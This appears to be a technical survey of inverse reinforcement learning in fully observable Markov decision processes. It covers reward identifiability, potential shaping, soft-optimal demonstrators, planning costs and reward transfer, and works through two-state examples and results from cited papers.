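# Inverse reinforcement learning in fully observable domains: when recovering a reward function is tractable

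## The problem, and what full observability supplies

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means working out a reward function from recorded behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each situation, or to each action taken in a situation. IRL assumes that the person or system being observed (the demonstrator, or "expert" in most papers) acts so as to collect a large total of those numbers over time. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes down the reward and a computer searches for behaviour that earns a lot of it. Russell (1998) posed the inverse problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*, and Ng and Russell (2000) gave it a mathematical form and three algorithms in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Control engineers know it as inverse optimal control, which *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues,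 2018) credits to Kalman's work of 1964.

Inverse reinforcement learning is useful in practice because rewards are often hard to write down, and demonstrating the task is easier. A reward for chess is simple (1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw), but one for driving is not. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) lists what a highway driver balances: the gap to the car in front, the distance from the curb and from pedestrians, a reasonable speed, and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng write that they can drive competently but could not confidently assign weights to these factors, and that in their experience engineers usually adjust a reward by hand until the behaviour looks right.

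Economists study the same problem for a different reason. They want to infer people's preferences so they can predict how people would respond to an untried tax or price. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey the economics literature alongside IRL and find that the two fields have arrived at much the same mathematics.

### Markov decision processes

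Most IRL work describes the demonstrator's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP models sequential choice with a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a reward function $R(s,a)$, a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and the dynamics $P(s' \mid s,a)$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The discount factor makes later rewards count for less, so a reward $t$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^t$ in the total. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state.

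The value of a state under a policy is the expected discounted total of rewards from that state onward:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s, \pi\right]$$

Write $V^*(s)$ for the highest value that any policy achieves from $s$. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$V^*(s) = \max_{a}\left[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s')\right]$$

Under this equation, the value of a state is the reward for the best available action plus the discounted value of the state that follows. The equation has exactly one solution, and choosing a maximising action in every state gives an optimal policy. *Reinforcement Learning* (Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, 1996) builds on another of Bellman's results, that at least one optimal policy is deterministic and stationary. Such a policy needs only one fixed action per state, regardless of the time or what happened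 before. Computing an optimal policy for a given reward is the forward problem.

A two-state example illustrates all of this. The states are A and B, and the actions are "stay" and "switch", which always work as named. Each step that starts in B earns 1, each step that starts in A earns 0, and the discount factor is 0.5. Staying in B forever earns 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, so B is worth 2. The best action in A is to switch, which earns 0 now and leads to B, so A is worth 0.5 × 2 = 1.

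| State | Action | Reward now | Discounted value of next state | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | 0 | 0.5 × 1 | 0.5 |
| A | switch | 0 | 0.5 × 2 | 1 |
| B | stay | 1 | 0.5 × 2 | 2 |
| B | switch | 1 | 0.5 × 1 | 1.5 |

The best policy therefore switches in A and stays in B.

A computer can reach the same numbers by value iteration, which starts from any guess at the values and repeatedly substitutes the latest guess into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. Starting from zero in both states, the first pass over the states (a sweep) gives 0 for A and 1 for B. The second gives 0.5 and 1.5, and the third 0.75 and 1.75. The largest error halves with each sweep because the discount factor is 0.5. The policy settles before the values do. After one sweep, the best choices under the estimates are already to switch in A and stay in B. Kaelbling and colleagues note that policies commonly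 settle before values in practice.

### The problem turned round

IRL replaces the reward in the MDP with demonstrations, which are recorded trajectories of states and the actions taken in them. In Ng and Russell's formulation, the demonstrator behaves optimally and the observer must find a reward function that explains the behaviour. They treat three cases. In the first, the observer knows the complete policy over a finite set of states. In the second, the state space may be infinite and the reward is a weighted sum of chosen features. In the third, which is more realistic, the observer has only a finite set of trajectories.

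In the two-state example, a record might show the agent switching in A, then staying in B twice. The observer knows what both actions do and has to explain the choices by assigning rewards to A and B. A higher reward for B would explain them, but so would equal rewards, since every choice would then be optimal.

Ng and Russell make the reward depend only on the state. Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the current step's reward therefore cancels when one compares actions taken in the same state. The demonstrator's choice between the two actions in A gives information only about which one leads to the better future, so an observer who does not know where the actions lead can conclude nothing from the choice.

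Behavioural cloning uses supervised learning to fit a direct map from states to actions, without assuming that the actions serve a goal. IRL fits a reward function that represents the goal, then derives the actions by planning.

### The two halves of full observability

A setting is fully observable when the demonstrator sees the true state while acting and the learner's records contain both that state and the action taken. A setting can meet one of these conditions but not the other.

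When the demonstrator can see the full state, an observer can treat behaviour as a function of the current state. A demonstrator who cannot see it has to act on memory and guesswork, and may do different things on two visits to the same state because the histories differ. The observer must then infer what the demonstrator believed as well as what they wanted. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2019) illustrates the extra machinery this takes, using a simulated agent that catches fireflies in virtual reality, a task borrowed from neuroscience. The method assumes that the agent knows the basic structure of the task, uses inference in a model of the task to identify the agent's beliefs, and fits flexible function approximators to values and policies across the whole space of possible parameters. None of this is necessary when the demonstrator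 sees everything relevant. An odd-looking action may still reflect an unusual reward or a mistake, but the observer need not consider what the demonstrator failed to notice.

Full observability on the learner's side prevents missing data from leading to a wrong explanation of the demonstrator's behavior. Osa and colleagues give the example of a person who walks around an obstacle that the robot's sensors miss. The robot records a detour across empty floor and learns to make it even when no obstacle is there. (An IRL method given the same record would have to assign a penalty to the floor where the obstacle stood.) Actions can also be missing from the record. When a teacher guides a robot's arm by hand, the log contains the positions but often not the control inputs, whereas remote operation usually yields both.

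None of this holds exactly on a real robot. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti et al., 2026) describes how a robot combines sensor data over time to estimate its own state and surroundings, so the logged "state" is itself an estimate. Treating it as the true state is probably harmless when the estimation error is small compared with the differences that drive the demonstrator's choices, and does more harm as the error grows.

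A learner can observe every state without knowing the dynamics, although full observability and known dynamics usually occur together. *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2021) describes the classical set-up, in which the learner has completely observable states and fully known transition probabilities. But a robot may log every position and command and still have no good model of how a soft object deforms under its gripper. When states are fully observable, each recorded state, action and next state is a sample from the dynamics, and a learner can estimate the transition probabilities from enough of these samples.

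### What the forward problem costs

When the state is observable and the dynamics are known, the forward problem is an ordinary MDP, which can be solved by dynamic programming methods such as value iteration. One sweep computes an average over all possible next states for every action in every state. This takes on the order of $|A||S|^2$ arithmetic operations, where $|A|$ and $|S|$ are the numbers of actions and states. If each action can lead to only a few next states, the number of operations falls to a small multiple of $|A||S|$.

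The difference is large even in toy problems. Abbeel and Ng experimented on a 128 by 128 grid, which has 16,384 states and four actions, each moving the agent to a neighbouring cell. A sweep that checked every cell as a possible next state would take about a billion operations, while one that considers only the four or so reachable cells takes about 260,000.

The number of sweeps depends on the discount factor, since each sweep multiplies the worst error by at most $\gamma$. Cutting the error a hundredfold takes at most 7 sweeps when $\gamma$ is 0.5, as in the two-state example, and about 460 when it is 0.99, the value Abbeel and Ng used. Policy iteration is the usual alternative when $\gamma$ is close to 1. It computes the exact value of the current policy by solving a system of linear equations, improves the action in every state, and repeats. In the two-state example, "always stay" has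 value 0 in A and 2 in B, and a single improvement changes the action in A to "switch", which makes the policy optimal. Policy iteration usually needs few rounds, but each takes on the order of $|S|^3$ operations to solve the linear equations, plus $|A||S|^2$ for the improvement.

A finite MDP has $|A|^{|S|}$ deterministic policies, far too many to enumerate, but Littman, Dean and Kaelbling explain in *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (1995) that linear programming finds the best one in polynomial time. They also wrote that nobody knew a strongly polynomial algorithm, meaning one whose operation count depends only on the numbers of states and actions and not on the size of the numbers in the rewards and probabilities. Ye proved in 2011 that policy iteration is strongly polynomial when the discount factor is fixed. *The Value Iteration Algorithm is Not Strongly Polynomial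 for Discounted Dynamic Programming* (2013) uses a three-state example in which making an inferior action's reward nearly as good as the best one's can force arbitrarily many sweeps before value iteration picks the right action. This matters less for IRL because a nearly optimal policy is often good enough.

Continuous variables increase the computation most. The simplest approach lays a grid over the state space, and $N$ points along each of $d$ dimensions make $N^d$ states. An object's position and velocity in three-dimensional space take six variables, so ten points for each give a million states. Doubling the resolution multiplies the number of states by 64 and the computation for a full sweep by about 4,000. Rawat and Rust cite a lower bound, proved by Chow and Tsitsiklis in 1989, showing that the computation required by any algorithm grows exponentially in this way in the worst case.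 Avoiding this growth requires a problem with special structure, or an approximation of the value function with far fewer parameters than states. With an approximation, the error in the values can be as large as the mismatch in the Bellman equation divided by $1-\gamma$, or 100 times the mismatch at a discount factor of 0.99.

Many IRL methods solve the forward problem repeatedly. They propose a reward, compute the behaviour it produces, compare that behaviour with the demonstrations, then adjust the reward and start again. A shorter planning horizon reduces the computation in each round, but Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the choice of horizon also affects how accurate the estimated reward is.

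### What counts as success

Success in inverse reinforcement learning can mean that the learner reproduces the demonstrator's behaviour, recovers the demonstrator's reward, or plans well when the dynamics change (transfer). Papers often establish one of these and leave readers to assume the others. Abbeel and Ng guarantee a policy that performs nearly as well as the demonstrator's under the demonstrator's unknown reward, but state explicitly that their algorithm may never find that reward.

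Success is also hard to measure. Arora and Doshi explain that the numerical distance between the learned and true rewards is a poor guide, because multiplying a reward by a positive constant or adding a constant to it does not change the best policy, while two rewards that differ in only a few places can produce quite different behaviour. A second measure counts how often the learned policy picks the demonstrator's action, but this treats all states alike, even though an error in one critical state may ruin the task. A third measure, the value lost under the true reward by following the learned policy, avoids both problems. However, it requires knowing the true reward, so it can be used only in tests where the experimenter chose that reward.

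The main argument for learning a reward is that rewards transfer to changed environments better than policies do, which holds if the reward is the right one. Suppose someone rewires the two-state example so that "stay" now moves the agent to the other state and "switch" keeps it in place. A copied policy chooses "switch" in A and remains there, earning nothing. A learner with the true reward replans, chooses "stay" in A and "switch" in B, and recovers the original values of 1 and 2. But a learner that had explained the original behaviour with a reward for choosing "switch" in A and "stay" in B would replan and still remain in A. That reward also fits every demonstration, so a perfect fit does not show that a learner has the right reward.

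Economists care most about transfer. Rawat and Rust describe a study in which Gillingham and colleagues estimated Danish households' preferences over cars under one of the world's highest new-car taxes, then computed what would happen under other tax rates. Denmark's tax had varied little in the past, which left little basis for predicting this directly, so the forecast depends on the estimated preferences being right.

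Whether any of these successes is achievable depends on three separate matters. Identification concerns whether unlimited data would determine the reward, and up to which transformations. Computation concerns whether the inference can be done in reasonable time, and data concerns how many demonstrations it takes. The three can differ in difficulty even with two states. Computation is trivial there, with only four deterministic policies to compare. The data needed depends on where the demonstrations start. A single demonstration from A shows the whole policy within two steps, but a demonstrator who starts in B stays there forever, so no amount of recording from that start would show what they do in A. Even an observer who has seen the whole policy cannot tell how much better B is than A.

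## Which reward functions the observed behaviour can identify

Even if an observer knows what the demonstrator does in every state and where every action leads, many different rewards would explain the behaviour. Together, these rewards form the feasible reward set. For a demonstrator who acts optimally, *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) defines this set as all the rewards under which the demonstrator's expected return equals the highest that any policy could achieve.

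How much the behaviour reveals about the reward function depends partly on whether the demonstrator always takes the best action. A demonstrator who does shows only which action is best, while one who sometimes takes a slightly worse action also shows, by how often they take it, how much worse it is.

### Demonstrators who always take the best action

Ng and Russell described the feasible set with linear inequalities. Their state-only reward is a vector $R$ with one entry per state. Let $P_\pi$ be the matrix of transition probabilities under the demonstrator's policy, and $P_a$ the matrix that results from taking action $a$ in every state. The policy's values satisfy $V = R + \gamma P_\pi V$, which gives $V = (I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R$. The policy is optimal exactly when no other action leads, on average, to a more valuable next state. $P_\pi V$ must therefore be at least as large as $P_a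 V$ in every entry:

$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0 \quad \text{for every action } a$$

Setting $R$ to zero makes the left-hand side zero, so the zero reward satisfies the inequalities whatever the demonstrator did. Any other constant reward also satisfies them. The sum of two solutions is another solution.

In the two-state example, both of the demonstrator's actions lead to B and both alternatives lead to A, so the inequalities require only that $V(B) \ge V(A)$. With a discount factor of 0.5, $V(B) = 2R(B)$ and $V(A) = R(A) + R(B)$, so this condition reduces to $R(B) \ge R(A)$. The true rewards, $R(A) = 0$ and $R(B) = 1$, satisfy it, as do $R(A) = 0$ and $R(B) = 1{,}000$.

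Ng and Russell's algorithm uses linear programming to pick the reward that separates the observed policy most clearly from the alternatives. This is a sensible way to avoid the zero reward, but the preference for clear separation comes from the algorithm and adds no information about the demonstrator.

The set grows when the reward can also depend on the action. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that an observer can explain a policy by paying a positive amount for whatever the demonstrator did and nothing for anything else. (The amounts cannot vary too much between states. If switching in A paid 100 and staying in B paid 1, an agent would do better to keep leaving B so that it could switch in A again.)

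### Potential shaping

Much of the ambiguity takes one form, called potential shaping. Choose any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state, and change the reward to

$$R'(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The agent now receives the discounted potential of the state it enters and pays the potential of the state it leaves. Over a trajectory, each receipt cancels the payment that follows it one step later. With bounded potentials and a discount factor below 1, only the very first payment survives:

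$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big(\gamma \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0)$$

Every policy's value from a state $s$ therefore changes by the same amount, $-\Phi(s)$, so the ranking of policies does not change.

In the two-state example, if B has a potential of 2 and A has a potential of 0, switching in A earns 0 + 0.5 × 2 − 0 = 1, and staying in A earns 0. Staying in B earns 1 + 0.5 × 2 − 2 = 0, and switching in B earns 1 + 0 − 2 = −1. An agent with this shaped reward still switches in A and stays in B, so an observer could not distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrator's.

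Suppose the two actions in A swap effects, so that "stay" leads to B and "switch" keeps the agent in A, while B's actions work as before. Under the shaped reward, choosing "switch" in A earns 1 at every step, for a total of 2, while leaving for B earns nothing. The agent therefore remains in A forever and collects a true return of 0, although moving to B and staying there would give a true return of 1. An agent that starts in B has no reason to remain there, since staying and leaving have the same value under the shaped reward.

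This failure is consistent with the proof, which holds for one set of dynamics at a time. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that shaping is harmless in every environment when the reward refers to the state that the agent enters. A learner that had stored the rule "receive half the potential of the next state" could recompute the rewards after the swap and plan correctly. But a reward over states and actions can depend on the old dynamics. The shaped reward above assigns 1 to the action "switch", which was right only while switching led to B.

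### Demonstrators who sometimes take worse actions

A soft-optimal demonstrator chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value. Write $Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a) V(s')$ for the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\lambda$ (the temperature) control how random the choices are. Then

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}}{\sum_{b} e^{Q(s,b)/\lambda}}, \qquad V(s) = \lambda \log \sum_{b} e^{Q(s,b)/\lambda}$$

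Rawat and Rust describe two sets of assumptions that lead to these same formulas. Economists assume that people always take the best action, but that temporary influences the analyst can't observe affect which action is best. IRL researchers usually assume that the agent gets a bonus for varied behaviour.

Dividing the probabilities of two actions in the same state and taking logarithms gives

$$\lambda \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(b \mid s)} = Q(s,a) - Q(s,b)$$

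Action probabilities thus determine only the differences between action values within a state. In the two-state example with $\lambda = 1$, the demonstrator heads for B with probability 0.62 and for A with probability 0.38 in both states. The logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities is 0.5, so heading for B is worth 0.5 more than heading for A.

How much is missing? Cao and colleagues count the unknowns. With $n$ states and $k$ actions there are $nk$ rewards to find, but the probabilities in each state sum to 1, so the policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers. One number per state is missing, and it is the value of that state. They prove that for any choice of values $v(s)$, however arbitrary, exactly one reward produces both those values and the observed policy:

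$$R(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

This is the logarithm of the policy (times $\lambda$) with potential shaping applied, where the potential is $-v$. A soft-optimal demonstrator's policy therefore determines the reward up to potential shaping, provided the observer knows the temperature, the discount factor and the dynamics. A constant potential adds a constant to the reward, so even the best results below recover the reward only up to a constant.

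Setting every $v(s)$ to zero leaves the logarithm of the policy as the reward. van der Laan and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, use it as the starting point of their method. It fits perfectly because the exponentials of the log-probabilities in a state sum to 1, which makes every state's value $\log 1 = 0$. No future is then better than any other, and the agent chooses on the immediate reward alone, which reproduces the observed probabilities. All three of these rewards give the same soft-optimal policy at $\lambda = 1$:

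| State | Action | True reward | Shaped reward | Logarithm of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | 0 | 0 | −0.97 |
| A | switch | 0 | 1 | −0.47 |
| B | stay | 1 | 0 | −0.47 |
| B | switch | 1 | −1 | −0.97 |

The argument about zero values does not depend on where the actions lead, so a soft-optimal planner with the log-policy reward will return the original policy under any dynamics. This reward therefore transfers exactly as well as a copied policy does. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove more generally that fitting a policy by maximum likelihood, as behavioural cloning does, is equivalent to a standard form of IRL that searches over the logarithms of the same policies. IRL can have an advantage over copying only if it makes assumptions about the reward or observes the demonstrator in more than one environment.

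Van der Laan and colleagues note that any policy that gives every action a positive probability is soft-optimal for some reward, so a perfect fit is not evidence that the observed behaviour is soft-optimal.

### Assumptions that remove the ambiguity

Many algorithms assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, so they estimate a few weights instead of a separate number for every state and action. Two sets of weights can produce the same soft-optimal behaviour only if the difference between their rewards is a shaping term or affects only unreachable states. With a handful of features and thousands of states, this is unlikely to happen by accident, but it can result from the choice of features. For example, a feature that measures discounted progress towards a goal has exactly the form of a shaping term, $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, so no amount of data from one environment would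 determine its weight. If the demonstrator never errs, linear features also fail to exclude the zero reward, because setting all the weights to zero makes every behaviour optimal.

**Rewards that depend only on the state.** Such rewards cancel when the observer compares two actions in the same state, which leaves only the futures:

$$\lambda \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(b \mid s)} = \gamma \sum_{s'} \big[P(s' \mid s,a) - P(s' \mid s,b)\big]\, v(s')$$

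The observer knows everything in this equation except the values. In the two-state example, the equation is 0.5 = 0.5 × (v(B) − v(A)), so B is worth exactly 1 more than A. Since the same two futures are available from both states, the difference in value must come from the reward, and R(B) − R(A) = 1. The never-erring demonstrator's behaviour showed only that this difference was not negative.

Cao and colleagues show that, with deterministic dynamics, the observer can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if chains of links connect all the states. Two states are linked if some state, possibly one of the two, offers a choice between them. The demonstrator's choice there reveals the difference between their values.

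A chessboard shows how this can fail. Suppose an agent must move to a neighbouring square at every step. Each move takes it to a square of the other colour, so it never chooses between a white and a black square. Adding 1 to the reward of every white square and subtracting $1/\gamma$ from that of every black one leaves the behaviour unchanged, because the discounted changes have the same total along every path from a given square. Giving the agent a "wait" action removes the problem, since it can then choose between its own square and a neighbouring one.

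Random transitions require a further condition, and it is enough to add that each state has as many actions with linearly independent effects as it has possible next states. Cao and colleagues say that Fu, Luo and Levine (2018) did not state precisely what their earlier theorem required of the actions, and that the theorem is false under some interpretations.

An observer can use the data to check the assumption that the reward is state-only, meaning that it depends only on the state. There are many more equations than unknown values, so most policies do not fit any state-only reward. The policy of a driver who dislikes braking, for instance, would probably not fit one, because the driver's reward depends on an action.

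In 2021, Kim and colleagues studied soft-optimal demonstrators with a finite horizon and a reward that stays the same as the deadline approaches. Cao and colleagues extended their result to random transitions and any known final reward. At the last decision there is no future to consider, so the action probabilities directly reveal differences in immediate reward. Earlier decisions combine the same rewards with the value of what follows, so the change in behaviour as time runs out makes it possible to separate immediate reward from future value.

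In the two-state example, two decisions are enough to identify the rewards up to an overall constant. The last decision reveals the reward difference between staying and switching in each state. The first decision, made in A, then reveals how much more a final decision in B is worth than one in A, which fixes the rewards in B relative to those in A.

For deterministic dynamics, a horizon of $d+1$ is long enough if the agent can remain in its starting state and reach every other state within $d$ moves. Otherwise, two loops through the starting state are enough if their lengths have no common factor. In one of Cao and colleagues' examples, A leads to B or C, C leads to B, and B leads back to A. The loops have lengths 2 and 3, and a horizon of 7 is long enough. The chessboard again fails the condition, because every loop on it has even length. This approach also requires many recordings of the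 whole task, since the policy is different at each time step.

**A known reward for one action in each state.** Economists often assume that they know the reward for one action in each state, typically doing nothing. Observed behaviour leaves one number per state undetermined, and this assumption supplies it, so the other rewards can be calculated. Van der Laan and colleagues show that any known weighted average of a state's rewards works too. In medicine, for example, a separate dataset of outcomes under current practice could supply the average reward in each state.

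Analysts often set the known reward to zero, as Rust did in his model of engine replacement. This assumption can give the wrong reward even when it fits the demonstrations perfectly. An observer of the two-state example might assume that staying earns nothing in either state, which is false for B. The only potential that makes both "stay" rewards zero is 0 for A and 2 for B, so this observer recovers the shaped reward that left the agent stuck in A.

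**Behaviour in two environments.** Suppose the same reward drives soft-optimal behaviour in two environments with different dynamics or discount factors. Each environment gives its own version of the formula for $R(s,a)$, with its own policy and unknown values. Setting the two versions equal produces $|A||S|$ equations for $2|S|$ unknown values. Cao and colleagues prove that any reward consistent with both policies is unique up to a constant if the environments are different enough. The exact requirement is that

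$$w(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, w(s') = \tilde w(s) - \tilde\gamma \sum_{s'} \tilde P(s' \mid s,a)\, \tilde w(s') \quad \text{for all } s, a$$

can hold only when $w$ or $\tilde w$ is the same in every state. In other words, there must be no shaping term, apart from a constant, that both environments would hide.

The two-state example and its swapped version meet this requirement. B's actions work the same way in both, so $w$ and $\tilde w$ must be equal. A's actions then imply that $w(A) = w(B)$. An observer who had also watched the demonstrator after the swap would have avoided the mistake that the swap exposed.

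Environments that differ only slightly can pass this test and still be of little use, because small errors in the estimated policies then cause large errors in the reward. Cao and colleagues recommend checking how sensitive the system of equations is to such errors. Rolland and colleagues also studied recovery from several experts in 2022. For demonstrators who do not randomise, Amin and Singh showed in 2016 that a suitable choice of environments identifies a state-only reward up to its scale and a constant. The scale stays unknown because such a demonstrator's behaviour does not show how strongly they prefer one action to another.

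### When a learner can do without the true reward

Some uses of a reward require none of these assumptions. Shaping changes the value of every policy from a given state by the same amount, so it does not change the difference between two policies' values. Van der Laan and colleagues conclude that, for a soft-optimal demonstrator and fixed dynamics and discount factor, any reward that fits the demonstrator's behaviour, including the logarithm of its policy, gives the right difference.

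In A, the agent can stay forever or switch to B and stay there. These options return 0 and 1 under both the true reward and the shaped reward, and −1.95 and −0.95 under the log-policy reward, so the difference is 1 in every case. A hospital comparing a proposed treatment rule with current practice could in principle estimate how often doctors choose each treatment, use the logarithms of those frequencies as the reward, and evaluate both rules with it. The hospital would have to make the strong assumption that the doctors' choices are soft-optimal for the outcomes it cares about, but it would not need to know the value of doing nothing.

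The true reward matters when the dynamics or the discount factor change, or when someone wants to interpret the reward, for instance to tell whether a driver cares more about speed or comfort.

Even then, the decision may not require the exact reward. Lazzati and Metelli observe that most existing methods take an arbitrary reward from the feasible set and plan as if it were the true one, without estimating how much worse the resulting policy could be. They propose choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case loss over all the rewards in the set. In the two-state example, if the demonstrator never errs and rewards depend only on the state, every feasible reward makes B at least as good as A. Heading for B after the swap is therefore safe, even though the observer doesn't know how much better B is. It is no longer safe if the reward can depend on the action, because the demonstrator might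 have liked the action "switch" itself. Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm handles a narrower task, estimating how much better one policy is than another.

### Transfer from one environment to another

Two papers from 2026 study what happens when a learner has to estimate a transferable reward from limited data. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) considers a source environment with demonstrations and a target environment in which the learner wants a good policy. The obvious modular method is to estimate the reward in the source, then plan in the target as if that estimate were correct. If the estimate doesn't satisfy the source's Bellman equation, the error carries over directly into the target's reward.

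Their alternative, the coupled minimax method, solves the equations for both environments together. It represents the values with one set of functions and uses a second set to find and penalise violations of either Bellman equation. The two methods give the same answer with unlimited data. When data are limited, solving the equations jointly cancels the leading effect of a poor fit to the source equation, but not errors in the estimated source dynamics, which affect both methods equally.

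The assumptions are substantial. Both environments must share their states, actions and reward. The source demonstrator must be exactly soft-optimal, and the main analysis treats its policy as known. The source data must cover the situations that a good policy would encounter in the target environment. The learner must also have removed the shaping ambiguity by fixing an average reward in each state. If that choice is wrong, as in the example where staying was supposed to earn nothing, better estimation brings the learner closer to the wrong reward.

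Hao and colleagues tested both methods on a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and 8 actions. They created the target by altering the clinical dynamics. In the comparison with the fewest demonstrations, they used 2,500 source episodes and 25,000 target episodes. At the lowest target temperature, 0.05, the coupled method reduced the mean squared error in the target's state values from 83.4 to 6.7. The resulting policy improved much less. Regret, the return lost relative to the best policy, fell from 0.171 to 0.168, and the reduction ranged from about 1% to 4% across the three temperatures tested. So the coupled method looks much more useful for predicting how well a policy will do than for finding a better one, at least in this simulator.

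A variant that started from the modular solution and learned a joint correction reduced the error in the target's state values about as much, to 6.4, but its error in the reward more than tripled, from 5.6 to 18.6. Hao and colleagues trace the increase to large errors for the no-treatment action, which served as the reference for every other reward. So good performance in a new environment is weak evidence that the learner has recovered the reward accurately.

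*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) lets the learner choose the environments in which it observes the demonstrator. This makes sense when the environment is easy to change but demonstrations are hard to collect, as when a laboratory can vary the friction or mass of an object but needs a skilled operator for each recording. The method assumes a finite list of available dynamics, a reward that is linear in known features, and a soft-optimal demonstrator with a known temperature. If the demonstrator departs from this model, the guarantees include an extra error proportional to how suboptimal the demonstrator is.

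The method measures how much the optimal policy under each set of dynamics would change if the reward's weights changed slightly. If a change in the weights would not affect the policy, as with a shaping term, demonstrations under those dynamics provide no information about that change. The learner first cycles through all the available dynamics to roughly estimate the weights. It then repeatedly requests a demonstration under the dynamics that would most reduce its remaining uncertainty about them.

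Villin and colleagues prove that the worst loss across the available dynamics shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. After the initial cycling, the rate does not depend on the number of available dynamics. Under other dynamics, loss also comes from aspects of the reward that matter there but that none of the available dynamics reveal, and more demonstrations cannot reduce this part of the loss.

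Their experiments illustrate this. They generated random environments with 20 states and 5 actions, gave each method 100 demonstrations from a training set of 10 dynamics, and measured the worst loss over 1,000 unseen dynamics. They used two kinds of training set, one in which the dynamics all differed from each other to a similar degree and one in which the differences were uneven. The losses below are multiplied by 100.

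| Method | Similar degree of difference | Uneven differences |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after initial cycling | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Earlier adaptive method (Buening and colleagues) | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Cycling through all dynamics | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Behavioural cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |

IRL in a single environment transferred worse than copying the policy. The features gave every state and action its own weight, so nothing restricted the reward and the shaping ambiguity remained. Seeing several environments made the learned reward useful. When the environments' dynamics differed evenly, the order in which the learner visited them hardly mattered. Careful selection helped mainly when some environments were much more informative than others.

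The version without initial cycling performed best, although the guarantee covers only the version with it. Villin and colleagues think this suggests that their theory requires more cycling than the method needs. The tests used simulated demonstrators in environments small enough for exact planning, so they do not show how well the approach works with human demonstrators or large state spaces.

In a second experiment, the learner could choose among 100 small mazes with rewards at three goals. When it chose actively from the start, it needed 20 demonstrations to match what cycling achieved with 100. It often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. A soft-optimal demonstrator in an open maze with no reachable goal wanders at random, which shows that none of the squares it can reach is worth more than another.

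## Matching feature counts with a linear reward

A learner that stays in the environment where it observed the demonstrator can often perform as well as they did without knowing their reward. The usual method assumes that the reward is linear in known features. Each state $s$ has a vector $\phi(s)$ of $k$ numbers, which might record whether a car is in the right lane or has just hit another car. The reward is $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$, where the learner knows the features but not the weights $w$. Since the weights are constant, they come outside the expectation in a policy's value:

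$$V(\pi) = E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, w \cdot \phi(s_t)\right] = w \cdot \mu(\pi), \qquad \mu(\pi) = E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\right]$$

The vector $\mu(\pi)$ contains the policy's feature expectations, which are the expected discounted totals of each feature. Two policies with the same feature expectations have the same value for any reward weights, so a learner that matches the demonstrator's feature expectations has the same value as the demonstrator under every linear reward, including the true one.

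Matching is also a convex problem. Each policy's feature expectations are a point in $k$-dimensional space. If a learner tosses a coin at the start of a run to decide which of two policies to follow throughout, the expectations of this mixed policy lie on the line between the two policies' points. The points that mixed policies can reach therefore form a convex set, so when searching for the one nearest the demonstrator's, any local optimum is also a global one.

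### Ng and Russell's linear programme

The first algorithm in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* gives every state its own reward, which amounts to one feature per state. Of all the rewards that satisfy the optimality inequalities, it chooses the one that maximises

$$\sum_{s} \min_{a \neq \pi(s)} \Big[(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R\Big](s) \;-\; c \sum_s |R(s)|$$

with every $|R(s)|$ below a fixed limit. The first term adds up, over all states, how much better the demonstrator's action is than the best alternative. The second, weighted by a constant $c$, favours rewards that are zero in most states. Without the limit, doubling any solution would improve it.

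In the two-state example, the advantage of the demonstrator's action is $R(B) - R(A)$ in both states. With a limit of 1, the programme returns −1 for A and 1 for B if $c$ is below 2, and zero for both if $c$ is above 2. The true rewards are 0 and 1, so the first answer produces the right behaviour, but the limit determines the size of its rewards.

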